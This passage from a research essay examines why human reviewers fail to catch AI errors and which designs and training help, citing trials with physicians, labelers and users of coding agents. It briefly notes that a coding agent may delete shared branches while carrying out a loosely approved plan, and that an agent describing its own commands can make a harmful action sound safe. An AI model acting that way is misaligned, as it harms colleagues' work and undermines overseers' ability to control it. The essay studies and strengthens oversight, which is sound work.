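Cognitive forcing improved detection here. When the AI was wrong, people followed its suggestion 16 percentage points less often, and nearly all of those cases became right answers, since the share of other mistakes hardly changed. But people still did much worse on these meals than people without AI, and their overall accuracy was about the same as when they saw the suggestion at once. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and 67% with cognitive forcing. So cognitive forcing raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points on the rest. With an AI that is right 98% of the time, the same changes would lower overall accuracy by about 4.5 points. The 5-point loss is a rough estimate,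 but it shows why a design that helps people catch errors may be a poor choice when errors are rare.

The experiment found no detectable difference between the three kinds of forcing, so it doesn't show that judging first is better than waiting. People also found these screens more complex. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the screens they liked and trusted least, so a company that chooses its review software by asking reviewers what they prefer may end up with a design that helps them less when the AI is wrong.

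### Doctors who judged first and then gave way

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of judging a case before seeing the AI's answer. Thirty physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's classification before they listened. The other half listened, gave their own answer and their confidence in it, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs.

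The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but then deliberately made it less accurate. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the next, and none of the last. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

In that block, the physicians who judged first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. This is weak evidence that judging first does harm, because each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely. The 95% confidence interval for the 12.5-point difference runs from about −2 to 27 points. Across all four blocks, the two groups did about equally well. The gap between them changed significantly from block to block, so the physicians who judged first had probably done slightly better in earlier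 blocks. The trial doesn't show that judging first helps or harms physicians' performance.

The physicians' accuracy before they saw the AI's answer stayed about the same throughout, and from the second block on it was higher than their accuracy after they saw it. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so anyone who switched to the AI's answer gave up a right one. The physicians had listened and formed their own judgments but sometimes deferred to the AI anyway, and the design did not prevent this.

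The physicians' confidence in their first answers also fell from block to block, although those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led physicians to question themselves instead of the AI. Only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked about changes in the system.

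*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar association between self-doubt and switching to an AI's answer. In one experiment, 27 students answered visual puzzles and rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before they saw the AI's answer. Committing to an answer first didn't ensure that they were confident in it, and when the AI disagreed, they switched to its answer 82% of the time if they had rated their confidence at 1, compared with 36% if they had rated it at 5.

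How much judging first helps probably also depends on the kind of error. Someone who has already picked out the rice in a photo can see that the AI's ingredient list leaves it out, but a doctor who thinks she heard a murmur can't point to anything that proves the AI wrong. Judging first should therefore help most against disengagement, when people would find the error if they looked, and least against deference.

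A company could still use first answers by sending every disagreement to a second reviewer, whatever the first reviewer finally decides. If the AI is right 98% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the reviewer is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on about 212 of 1,000 outputs, including 16 of the AI's 20 errors. But a second reviewer has to check all 212, and the first reviewer has to do the whole task by hand.

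Reviewers may not need to do everything by hand before the AI helps them. In a thesis partly about how pilots decide to divert flights, Zhang suggests that AI should support the steps leading up to a decision and recommend an answer only towards the end. For a labeler, the AI might first highlight the 2020 column and the relevant accounting rule, then show its figure after she has read them.

### When the AI gives reasons

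An explanation should make checking easier. If it cites the third row under 2019 as the source of 869, the labeler can find the mistake in seconds. If it only describes 869 as consistent with the company's industry and recent growth, she has more to read but no quicker way to check. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* reports that, in many studies, explanations failed to stop people from accepting wrong answers. Researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington found that the outcome depends on whether an explanation changes the effort required to engage with it and the benefit of doing so.

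Explanations can also persuade people who don't check them. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes a 2021 study in which explanations could make people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. This effect may be weaker for people who know the subject. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI skin-diagnosis tool that explained its reasoning. Its explanations still misled people with clinical training, but much less than they misled others.

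### Did agreeing with the AI do harm?

In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) report a field experiment in which 228 people screened 48 entries to a global health competition. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 were experts and 156 were non-expert community screeners. Some worked without AI, others saw whether GPT-4 would pass or reject each entry, and the rest also saw its written reasons.

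Over 3,002 decisions, people with AI assistance were 19% more likely to agree with the AI's recommendations, particularly when it recommended rejection. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, found that rejections increased by 9 percentage points and that people given written reasons were 12 points more likely to follow the AI on subjective criteria.

More agreement does no harm if the recommendations are good, and these seem to have been fairly good. In the 2025 paper, both groups with AI made better decisions than people who worked alone. Adding reasons increased agreement but did not improve decisions further. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes a later version of the paper, in which the recommendations improved decisions only when they came without reasons. People given reasons rejected substantially more entries that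 an expert panel thought should go forward.

Agreeing with the AI was not harmful in itself, but its written reasons probably did some harm. How much depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article by the technology consultancy Okoone, reports that people with written reasons also let through fewer weak entries. A competition that can easily drop weak entries later should mind this trade-off more than a bank screening for fraud. Okoone also puts overall agreement at about 75% with or without reasons, compared with 54% among people who worked alone. If that is right, the reasons affected which recommendations people followed more than how many.

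A "wrongful" rejection in this experiment is one that the panel of four experts disagreed with. Nobody knows which entries would have succeeded. Experts disagree a lot about which AI safety proposals are worth pursuing, and they may also disagree a lot about health innovations.

Some evidence also suggests that an AI's reasons can help reviewers who examine them. Lane tracked evaluators' mouse movements and found that those who engaged more deeply with the AI's objections on objective criteria overruled it more often, especially when it gave reasons. But engagement wasn't randomly assigned, so people who already suspected a mistake may have looked more closely.

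### Explanations that did help people find errors

The experiments by Cohen and colleagues separate detection from rejection unusually well. One gave 100 students visual puzzles, and another gave 80 students logic questions from the entrance test for US law schools. In both, the AI was right on six of ten questions. The researchers counted how often students accepted its right answers and how often they replaced its wrong answers with the right one:

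| Task and help | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, AI's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles, AI's probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic questions, AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic questions, AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic questions, expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
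| Logic questions, AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the logic questions, the AI's explanations helped students accept more of its right answers and correct more of its wrong ones. The students also scored higher than the AI's own 60%, which is rare in this kind of research, but they still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

On the visual puzzles, by contrast, students who read the AI's explanations corrected the fewest errors of any group with AI help, though the differences could be due to chance. In the smaller experiment, with 27 students, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37% to 50%. Then reading an explanation barely changed accuracy, at 49%, but made students more confident.

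A reader can check an explanation of a logic question line by line against the question's text, but an explanation of a visual puzzle describes shapes in words, which the reader has to turn back into shapes. This may account for the difference, but the two experiments also used different AI models, so we can't be sure. The students were also probably better at following arguments than many reviewers.

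Explanations can also lead reviewers to reject more AI outputs without making their decisions more accurate. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a study in which an AI predicted from people's biographies whether they were teachers or professors. When its explanations highlighted words such as "he" and "she" rather than words relevant to the job, participants suspected bias and were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule it. The extra rejections were no more accurate.

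An interface can also explain why the AI's answer differs from the one a person would probably have given. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested this with 628 people in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. Compared with ordinary explanations, these explanations improved people's ability to decide without help and didn't make their decisions with AI less accurate. For example, a labeler might read that the total includes leased vehicles, which people often leave out. She could then apply that rule to the next table, but the experiment doesn't show that she would catch more of the AI's mistakes.

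These explanations can't help a reviewer who doesn't read them. The Harvard Business School AI Institute discusses a 2025 working paper by Alex Chan on how people tend to avoid the explanations an AI offers.

### Showing how sure the AI is

A screen can show the AI's confidence in each figure, such as 97% for one and 58% for another. This targets vulnerability and should direct the reviewer's effort to the second figure. It works to the extent that the AI's errors are among its low-confidence outputs.

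In *To Trust or to Think*, one of the groups that saw the AI's suggestion at once also saw the AI's confidence when that confidence was low. This group did not do detectably better than the group with only an explanation. The students who saw probabilities for the visual puzzles corrected 37.5% of errors, the highest rate in that experiment, but this could also be due to chance.

On the logic questions, showing probabilities seems to have made students reject more of the AI's answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Students who saw probabilities corrected 7.5 percentage points more of the AI's errors than students who saw only its answer, but they also accepted 7.5 points fewer of its right answers. Because most of the AI's answers were right, their accuracy was slightly lower. The AI often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers on these questions,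 so its confidence was a poor guide to where the errors were. A company should test for this before it shows reviewers confidence figures, for example by checking how many of the errors in a few hundred past outputs with known answers the AI was sure about.

Overall accuracy figures are easier to provide but less useful. The physicians' 96% described how the AI had performed in validation, and nothing on their screen changed when it started to fail. Because every physician got the same figure, the trial can't show how much it contributed to their deference. A figure for recent cases of the same type would have dropped, but calculating it requires the correct answers, which may take weeks to get in a hospital. More detailed information doesn't always improve decisions. Spitzer and Holstein's charts of where an AI was accurate made people act more on their opinion of the AI, without detectably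 improving the accuracy of their decisions.

### Making approval as much work as rejection

On many screens, approving takes one click and rejecting takes much longer. In a study by Beck and colleagues, labelers flagged fewer suggestions, both correct and incorrect, when they had to supply the correct value. A company can reduce this imbalance by making rejection easier or approval harder, and I expect the two to have quite different effects.

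A one-click "reject" button that passes the figure to a colleague makes rejecting it easier, but reading the table takes as long as before. A labeler can now reject the figure, as well as approve it, without reading the table. Easier rejection therefore suits jobs in which a missed error is much worse than a false alarm.

The company could instead ask the labeler to click on the cell in the table that supports the AI's figure before she can approve it. She would then find 869 under 2019 and probably notice the year. Because she has to look at the table before approving, she should catch more wrong rows and wrong years. This wouldn't help with a misapplied accounting rule, because the figure would be where the AI found it. Some software already uses a similar check for dangerous actions, such as making people type a project's name before they can delete it, though they can copy and paste the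 name.

Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches by planting errors for reviewers to find. The second also costs more. If clicking on the right cell takes ten seconds and 98 of 100 figures are correct, the company pays for about 17 minutes of work to catch at most two errors.

### Fewer and clearer approval requests

A developer who supervises a coding agent has a different problem, because most of the requests she gets aren't worth reading. A redesigned prompt would appear only for commands that could affect other people or destroy something she can't restore. It would also describe the command's effect instead of showing a line of code. For example, she might read that the agent is about to delete 14 branches on the shared server and that her colleagues will lose them too. This would raise the share of dangerous requests among those she sees and make their severity obvious. It should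 also raise her self-efficacy, because she can judge the effect even if she can't decipher the command.

The evidence that interface design keeps reviewers checking is indirect. Claude Code users reject a far larger share of the agent's plans than of its permission prompts, perhaps because plans are easier to understand. Reducing the number of requests probably won't be enough, since Anthropic's paid testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. If the wording of the prompts was part of the problem, clearer descriptions might help more than longer gaps between prompts. A company could test these two changes separately.

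Reviewers can miss harmful actions even when requests are clearer. A developer who approves a plan to "clean up old branches" hasn't approved any particular deletion, and the agent may do harm in carrying out the plan. If the agent also describes each command, a description based on its own misunderstanding will sound safe. A better description would come from a separate program that works out what the command would delete.

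Fewer requests may also affect confident and doubtful people differently. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of selectivity with a series of personal finance decisions. Some people got AI advice on every decision, while others used an AI that openly gave advice on only some decisions, which the researchers had chosen at random. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the advice they got when the AI was selective, while those who didn't tended to accept less.

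The knowledgeable participants seem to have found it tiring to weigh the AI's advice against their own opinion. When the AI advised on everything, they accepted less of its advice over time, although all of it was appropriate. A rising rejection rate can therefore also be a sign of fatigue. Fewer requests could make it easier for a reviewer to consider each one properly. But the experiment included no bad advice, so accepting more was an improvement, and the results don't show that people would notice bad advice.

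### Leaving people the hard cases

A company can let the AI decide high-confidence cases and send only the rest to reviewers. Reviewers who see only doubtful cases will find errors more often, which gives them more reason to check.

After their visual puzzle experiment, Cohen and colleagues estimated what effect such an arrangement would have had, though no student actually worked this way. They took the answers of the students who had seen probabilities and replaced them with the AI's whenever its top option was far enough ahead of the next one. Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 69.5%, and the whole gain came from the AI's right answers, which students had often overruled. But the share of wrong AI answers that ended up corrected fell from 37.5% to 31.2%.

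The main weakness of sending reviewers only the cases the AI is unsure about is that nobody reviews its confident errors. A company can at least measure the problem by mixing some confident cases into the reviewers' queue. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking trial, the AI was wrong about roughly 125 of the 1,638 sentences it was sure of, so a random sample of 100 of those sentences would contain about eight errors. Catching those eight wouldn't make the output much safer, but it would show that the AI's confidence isn't reliable.

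A steady supply of hard cases might also make reviewers doubt themselves. A labeler who used to get most tables right would now struggle with many of them, and nobody would see the easy ones she could have handled. None of these studies followed people long enough to show whether this happens. Telling her how she compares with the AI on the same hard cases might help, since she may be doing better than it is.

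### Planted errors with immediate feedback

Airports have long used fake threats to keep baggage screeners alert. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener flags the bag, she sees a message that the threat was artificial, and if she lets it through, she sees a message that she missed one. She therefore sees threats much more often than passengers carry them, and she gets feedback that her ordinary work almost never provides.

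A labeling company could do the same by planting wrong figures. Catching one would show the labeler that she can find mistakes (self-efficacy), and seeing them regularly would remind her that there are mistakes to find (vulnerability). Immediate feedback also lets the software remove the planted error before anyone acts on it, which is essential if the error is a wrong dose in a patient's record.

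Laboratory experiments on visual search help explain why this might work. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but about 30% when only one image in 100 did. Later experiments by the team found that people became more reluctant to report targets when they were rare, but no worse at telling them from other objects. Short bursts of images with frequent targets and full feedback kept people willing to report targets in later stretches when they were rare.

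This implies that planted errors may mostly lower the threshold for rejection. To see what that would mean, take a reviewer with a *d*′ of 3.0 who treats a missed error as ten times as bad as a false alarm and sets her threshold accordingly. Her best threshold depends on how common errors are:

| | 1% of outputs wrong | Same outputs, with errors planted in 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 77% | 91% |
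| Right outputs rejected | 1.2% | 4.9% |

She also catches more of the real errors, because she can't tell them from the planted ones. But real errors are rare, so in 1,000 outputs she would catch between one and two more of them and reject about 35 more correct outputs. The company would benefit only if missing an error is more than about 26 times as bad for it as a false alarm. That is easily true of missing a bomb, and probably of a deleted database, but perhaps not of a wrong emissions figure.

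The calculation leaves out reviewers' effort. Yin and colleagues' model predicts that paying reviewers to catch planted errors will make them check harder, which would raise *d*′. A reviewer who now approves everything unread has the most room to improve. But the effect may not last unless the planting continues. Programmers who had just seen an AI's code fail seemed to stay alert for only one more task.

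AI errors are also harder to plant than guns, because airports know roughly what a weapon looks like in a bag, while an AI's next mistake may be of a kind nobody has seen. Labelers who practise on misread digits may get used to looking only for those. They may also come to regard every error as a test. If 1% of ordinary outputs are wrong and the company plants errors in another 5%, about five in six of the errors they meet will be artificial, and they might understandably stop worrying about what a real one could do. Regularly adding new kinds of error should at least keep them from looking for only one kind.

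Nobody seems to have published a long trial in which professional reviewers of AI output check work containing planted errors and get immediate feedback. Such a trial would need to count the real errors reviewers find, because they catch planted ones partly by learning what those look like.

### The designs compared

| Design | What it targets | Best evidence | Detection or only rejection? | Known failure |
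|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first or other cognitive forcing | Reward for not looking | *To Trust or to Think*: 27% right when the AI erred, up from 8%. Schlicker and colleagues: no overall gain | Detection, if the error is easy to see | People who doubt themselves abandon right answers |
| Explanations | Cost of checking | Cohen and colleagues: 47.5% of errors corrected on logic questions, up from 27.5% | Detection, if people can check the reasons | Persuasive reasons for wrong answers, as in Lane and colleagues |
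| AI's confidence | Vulnerability | Cohen and colleagues: no significant gain | Apparently only rejection on logic questions | The AI can be sure and wrong |
| One-click rejection | Cost of rejecting | Beck and colleagues: more flags, no gain in accuracy | Mostly rejection | More false alarms |
| Showing the evidence before approving | Reward for not looking | No direct trial | Probably detection | Slow, and misses errors of interpretation |
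| Fewer, clearer requests | Fatigue and self-efficacy | Anthropic: users reject 39% of plans and 3% of prompts | Unknown | Harm in the details of an approved plan |
| Only hard cases for people | Wasted effort | Cohen and colleagues: accuracy of 69.5%, up from 60.5%, in a calculation | Neither, since the gain came from fewer false alarms | Nobody sees the AI's confident errors |
| Planted errors with feedback | Vulnerability and self-efficacy | Wolfe and colleagues: fewer misses in laboratory searches | Mostly rejection, unless people also check harder | People learn to find only the planted kinds |

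## Training, feedback and working conditions

A labeler needs training to recognize when a figure breaks an accounting rule, even if a better interface shows her where the AI found it. She also needs working conditions that let her use that training. The training has to improve her skill at finding errors as well as her self-efficacy, since the programmers who worked with a coding agent felt sure of solutions in which they had missed a defect.

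### Where self-efficacy comes from

In his 1977 paper, Bandura named four sources of people's belief that they can do something: their own successes and failures, watching other people, what others tell them, and how their body feels. A company could use each of these to help a labeler, though any of them can also mislead her.

| Source | Training for a labeler | How it can mislead her |
|---|---|---|
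| Mastery | She checks tables with known errors and learns at once which ones she missed | Easy practice errors make her overestimate herself |
| Watching others | A colleague with similar experience shows how she traced a wrong figure to the wrong year | Following someone's reasoning is easier than finding the error alone |
| Persuasion | Her supervisor tells her that she can find these errors | It may not be true |
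| Bodily state | She learns to treat tiredness as a reason for a break, instead of a sign that she is bad at the job | She may feel alert and still miss errors |

Bandura thought mastery had the strongest effect on self-efficacy. Persuasion has a weaker effect because it gives people no experience of their own to rely on, and a few failures can undo it. In his experiments with people who were severely afraid of snakes, those who handled a snake with a therapist's help gained more self-efficacy than those who only watched someone else handle one.

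A labeler who approves a wrong figure gets no sign of the mistake, unlike someone trying to hold a snake, who can see whether she has succeeded. After 1,000 approvals without a complaint, the labeler may feel very experienced even if she has missed every error. Ordinary review work can therefore make reviewers feel they have mastered the task when they haven't, which is the main reason to give them feedback.

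### Practising on known errors

Suppose a labeler spends a day on 100 tables, 50 of which contain a wrong figure. She judges each table, says how sure she is, and then sees the right answer and the rule behind it. If she gets this feedback straight away, she still remembers which row she read and can work out where she went wrong. If she got only a score at the end of the month, she would know that she had made mistakes but not where.

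This exercise should improve her skill and her calibration. She learns rules she didn't know, and she finds out that she catches nearly every figure from the wrong year but few that break a rule. Her self-efficacy should then rise for wrong-year errors and fall for rule violations. Planted errors in live work can teach some of the same things, but in a practice exercise her mistakes harm nobody and the trainer can choose which errors she sees.

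The practice set has to be fairly large. If a labeler catches three of ten rule errors, her true catch rate could be from about 7% to 65%. Catching 15 of 50 narrows the range to about 18% to 45%. The trainer should also tell her that errors are much rarer in real work, or she may reject far too many figures.

Warning the labeler that the AI makes mistakes helps less. It can make her more suspicious, but it doesn't help her tell a wrong figure from a right one. The table uses invented numbers to show what this could mean for 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong, if she starts with a sensitivity (*d*′) of 1.

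| | Before | After a warning | After practice that raises *d*′ to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, of 20 | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| Right outputs rejected, of 980 | 65 | 155 | 65 |

The warning leads to four more caught errors but 90 more false alarms. Practice leads to eight more caught errors with no extra false alarms, if it raises *d*′ that much. The effect of encouragement is harder to predict. It might persuade a labeler who defers too readily to stand by her own answer, but another might take it as permission to read faster.

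### Showing people that they overestimate themselves

In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), He and colleagues tested whether showing people their mistakes would help them judge when to rely on an AI. The 249 participants answered multiple-choice logic questions, first alone and then again after seeing advice from an AI that was right on four of every six. After six questions, they estimated how many they had got right. About half then did four more with a tutorial, which gave the right answer and explained why their own choice was wrong. The others did the same four without feedback. Everyone then answered another six questions.

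Among 87 people who had misjudged their first score and then taken the tutorial, the average error in estimating their score fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Accuracy rose from 46% to 51% among those who had overestimated themselves, though this could be chance. It fell from 73% to 55% among those who had underestimated themselves.

Luck could produce much of this pattern, so the tutorial may not have harmed the underestimators. If everyone in a group could expect to get about 3.5 of six questions right, and guessed that they had, those who happened to get five right would count as underestimators and those who got two right as overestimators. In the next round, both groups would score about 3.5 on average, so the underestimators would seem to have got worse and the overestimators better, with or without a tutorial. Their estimates would also seem to have become more accurate, because the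 researchers picked people whose first estimates were wrong.

Comparing everyone who took the tutorial with everyone who didn't avoids this problem. In that comparison, He and colleagues found no detectable difference in accuracy or in how well people relied on the AI. They suggest that the benefit to one group cancelled out the harm to the other. A simpler explanation is that four questions changed very little. Either way, the experiment gives no good reason to avoid telling capable reviewers about their mistakes.

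### Exercises that calibrate confidence

Longer training looks more promising. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), Ma and colleagues gave 241 people the same kind of income prediction task that Spitzer and Holstein used. Participants made ten practice predictions, then 20 that counted. One group had to name features that pointed to the opposite answer and say why their own answer might be wrong. Another bet coins on each answer. A third first made 20 extra predictions, with feedback after each one on whether they had been too sure or not sure enough, and later compared their confidence with their accuracy in a chart. The rest had no exercise.

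The researchers measured calibration by grouping each person's answers by how sure the person had been, then averaging the gaps between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A perfectly calibrated person would score zero. If someone was 90% sure of ten answers and got seven right, and was 60% sure of another ten and got six right, the gaps would be 20 points and zero, for an average of 10 points.

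Arguing against one's own answer, getting feedback and betting all made people more accurate than doing no exercise. The first two also improved calibration, but betting did not detectably improve it. People who did no exercise were the worst calibrated, yet they considered their confidence more appropriate than the two well-calibrated groups considered theirs. This is another reason not to ask reviewers whether they need training.

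The feedback group also had 20 more rounds of practice with the answers, so we can't tell how much of their improvement came from learning about income and how much from learning about their own ability. This hardly matters to an employer, because good training should teach both.

Ma and colleagues then gave 117 other people an AI that was right 75% of the time and showed its confidence. About half did the feedback training first, and this group was more accurate than the rest, both before and after seeing the AI's advice. The trained group rejected fewer of the AI's right answers but did not accept detectably fewer of its wrong ones. For a reviewer, that would mean fewer false alarms but no detectable increase in errors caught.

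The training also had a drawback. When trained people disagreed with the AI, they more often went with whichever of the two was more confident. This worked when the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. When the AI had high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one, trained people made more errors than untrained people. Reviewers therefore also have to learn where the AI is overconfident, which they can't learn by studying their own judgment.

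### Trained doctors who still followed bad advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the physicians. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

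Physicians who got only sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who got some faulty ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The second group also got sound recommendations on three cases. If their scores on those three were unaffected, they lost about 28 points on each case with a faulty recommendation.

The trial shows that 20 hours of training does not make physicians immune to AI errors, but the training may still have helped. Every participant had taken it, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. The trial also had no group working without AI. The abstract suggests that the course covered how language models work and fail in general. A course in which physicians practised on wrong diagnoses and learned which ones they had missed might have prepared them better,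 but nobody has compared the two.

Experience helps reviewers stay accurate when an AI is wrong, but apparently not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

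### What phishing training achieved

Security departments have tried to train people to spot rare deceptions for far longer than AI companies have. They usually send employees a fake phishing email and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks the link. This resembles practice with known errors and quick feedback, so we might expect it to work well.

Grant Ho and colleagues tested anti-phishing training on more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, who received ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months. Their results, published in 2025, showed that trained employees fell for the fake emails less often than untrained ones, but by less than two percentage points. Having recently completed the annual security course made no detectable difference. In 2022, Daniele Lain and colleagues reported a 15-month experiment with more than 14,000 employees of one company, in which similar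 training made people somewhat more likely to fall for later phishing emails. The researchers suspected that the training gave people a false sense of security.

The results at UC San Diego Health were probably weak because hardly anyone took the lesson. Most people spent a minute or less on the page, and many closed it immediately. Employees who completed an interactive lesson did noticeably better afterwards, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The method also gave feedback only to people who clicked, so those who recognised the email or were too busy to open it learned nothing.

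Reviewers should be easier to train, because checking is their job and they could practise on a hundred examples in a day instead of one a month. But given the trial results, a company should judge a course by comparing trained and untrained reviewers on errors they haven't seen before, preferably some weeks later, rather than by how many people attended or enjoyed it.

Lain and colleagues also gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails, and enough people kept using it for the company to detect new phishing campaigns quickly. Only a few alert employees were needed, since one report can protect everybody. A company that sends the same kind of AI output to many labelers could benefit in the same way if it uses one labeler's rejection to search for similar errors elsewhere.

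### When checking makes people surer

Telling people to verify AI output is probably the most common and cheapest form of training. Columbia University's *aiX Weekly* (July 2026), a newsletter about AI in higher education, described an experiment in which Recchia and colleagues had 106 freelancers check GPT-4's answers. It reported that reviewers told to verify the output grew more confident in the answers, even wrong ones. Later recruits earned an extra $15 for every right answer and had no time limit, but their confidence rose in the same way.

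All 106 freelancers did the research, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without it. The newsletter's summary could still leave the impression that the instruction to verify caused the harm.

Another ten people answered the questions by searching online, without seeing GPT-4's answers. They were right 73% of the time, about the same as everyone else. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answers lowered anyone's score. But the top scores show that a non-expert could find most of the right answers online, so skill at searching may be worth teaching. Recchia and colleagues tried to capture the two best searchers' methods by training a language model on 72 records of their research, but the model's answers did not improve.

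Tian Zheng, the statistics professor who reviews the newsletter, suggests teaching people to look for reasons an answer could be wrong instead of just telling them to check it. A labeler who tries to confirm that the table contains 869 will find the number and stop. If she asks how 869 could be wrong, she has a reason to look at the year above the column.

There is some evidence that considering opposing arguments makes people more accurate. In an experiment by Ma and colleagues, arguing against their own answers made people more accurate, although no AI was involved and people found this exercise more demanding than the others. In a preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, reading arguments for both answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, and they detected no improvement in overall accuracy.

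### Quotas, skipping and overruled rejections

A well-trained labeler may still have too little time to check properly. Workers in the emissions experiment spent an average of 55 seconds on each screen, or about 65 screens an hour. If her employer expects 120 an hour, she has 30 seconds for each, and more training won't make that enough. A quota also gives her more reason to skip the check, because clicking "correct" is the quickest way to meet it.

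A labeler who isn't allowed to skip a table she doesn't understand has to guess, and her guess looks like any other judgment in the records. If she could skip it, she could act on her doubts, and the company would learn which tables its labelers find too hard. The company would have to make sure, though, that people don't skip everything that takes effort.

Penalties for mistaken rejections can do more damage still. Suppose a labeler gains *g* when she rejects an output and turns out to be right, and loses *l* when she turns out to be wrong, while nobody ever traces an approval back to her. If she thinks the output is wrong with probability *w*, rejecting it pays only if

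*w* × *g* > (1 − *w*) × *l*, which means *w* > *l* / (*g* + *l*).

If a supervisor's complaint about a mistaken rejection bothers a reviewer nine times as much as thanks for a correct one pleases her, rejecting an output is worthwhile for her only when she is more than 90% sure it is wrong. She will approve an output that she thinks is 85% likely to be wrong. If the supervisor also overrules half of her correct rejections and counts them as mistakes, she does best never to reject anything, because even when she is certain that an output is wrong, she is as likely to get a complaint as thanks. She may still feel able to spot errors, but she has lost response efficacy, the belief that rejecting a wrong output will have a good result.

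In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the health insurer Cigna used software to compare patients' diagnoses with the tests and treatments the company accepted for them, and that its doctors signed off denials of the mismatches in bulk. According to internal records, the doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours of work, whereas one minute per request would have taken 5,000 hours. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that doctors could submit 50 denials in about ten seconds without opening the patients' files.

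Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the process speeds up payment for routine tests, doesn't deny anyone care because it takes place after treatment, and uses software that matches codes without AI. The case is therefore only an analogy for AI review, although the doctors' job of approving what a system had proposed was much the same. If ProPublica's account is accurate, self-doubt had nothing to do with the lack of checking, since the doctors were qualified and the process didn't require them to read anything. Better training in spotting wrongful denials would have changed very little.

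### What graders felt when they became overseers

A reviewer's job can also be impossible because nobody has explained what it is. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, researchers in Germany ran workshops in 2025 with 12 people who had experience of grading university tests in programming or psychology. They gave each participant 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer.

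Most of the reviewers began by regrading every answer and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon realised that they couldn't finish and were saving no time. Some felt frustrated or stressed, and others felt bored, tired or useless. One psychologist knew she was supposed to oversee the AI but fell back into her old grading habits because the answers looked like an ordinary exam.

Their reactions also show that rejecting an AI's output can upset the reviewer. One participant looked for tests where the AI had been too generous, which seemed the most efficient approach, but felt bad about taking points away from students. Another looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed, and had a better time than the rest of the group. Both were correcting errors, but only the second could see this as helping someone. A hospital or labeling company could therefore tell reviewers whom their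 corrections have protected.

When the groups designed their own software, all of them included ways to pick out the answers most worth checking. Two groups left out the button for accepting each answer so that nobody would feel obliged to go through them all. The workshops were small and short, and the researchers did not count how many errors anyone found, so they are better evidence of how the work feels than of how to do it well.

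### Skills that fade without use

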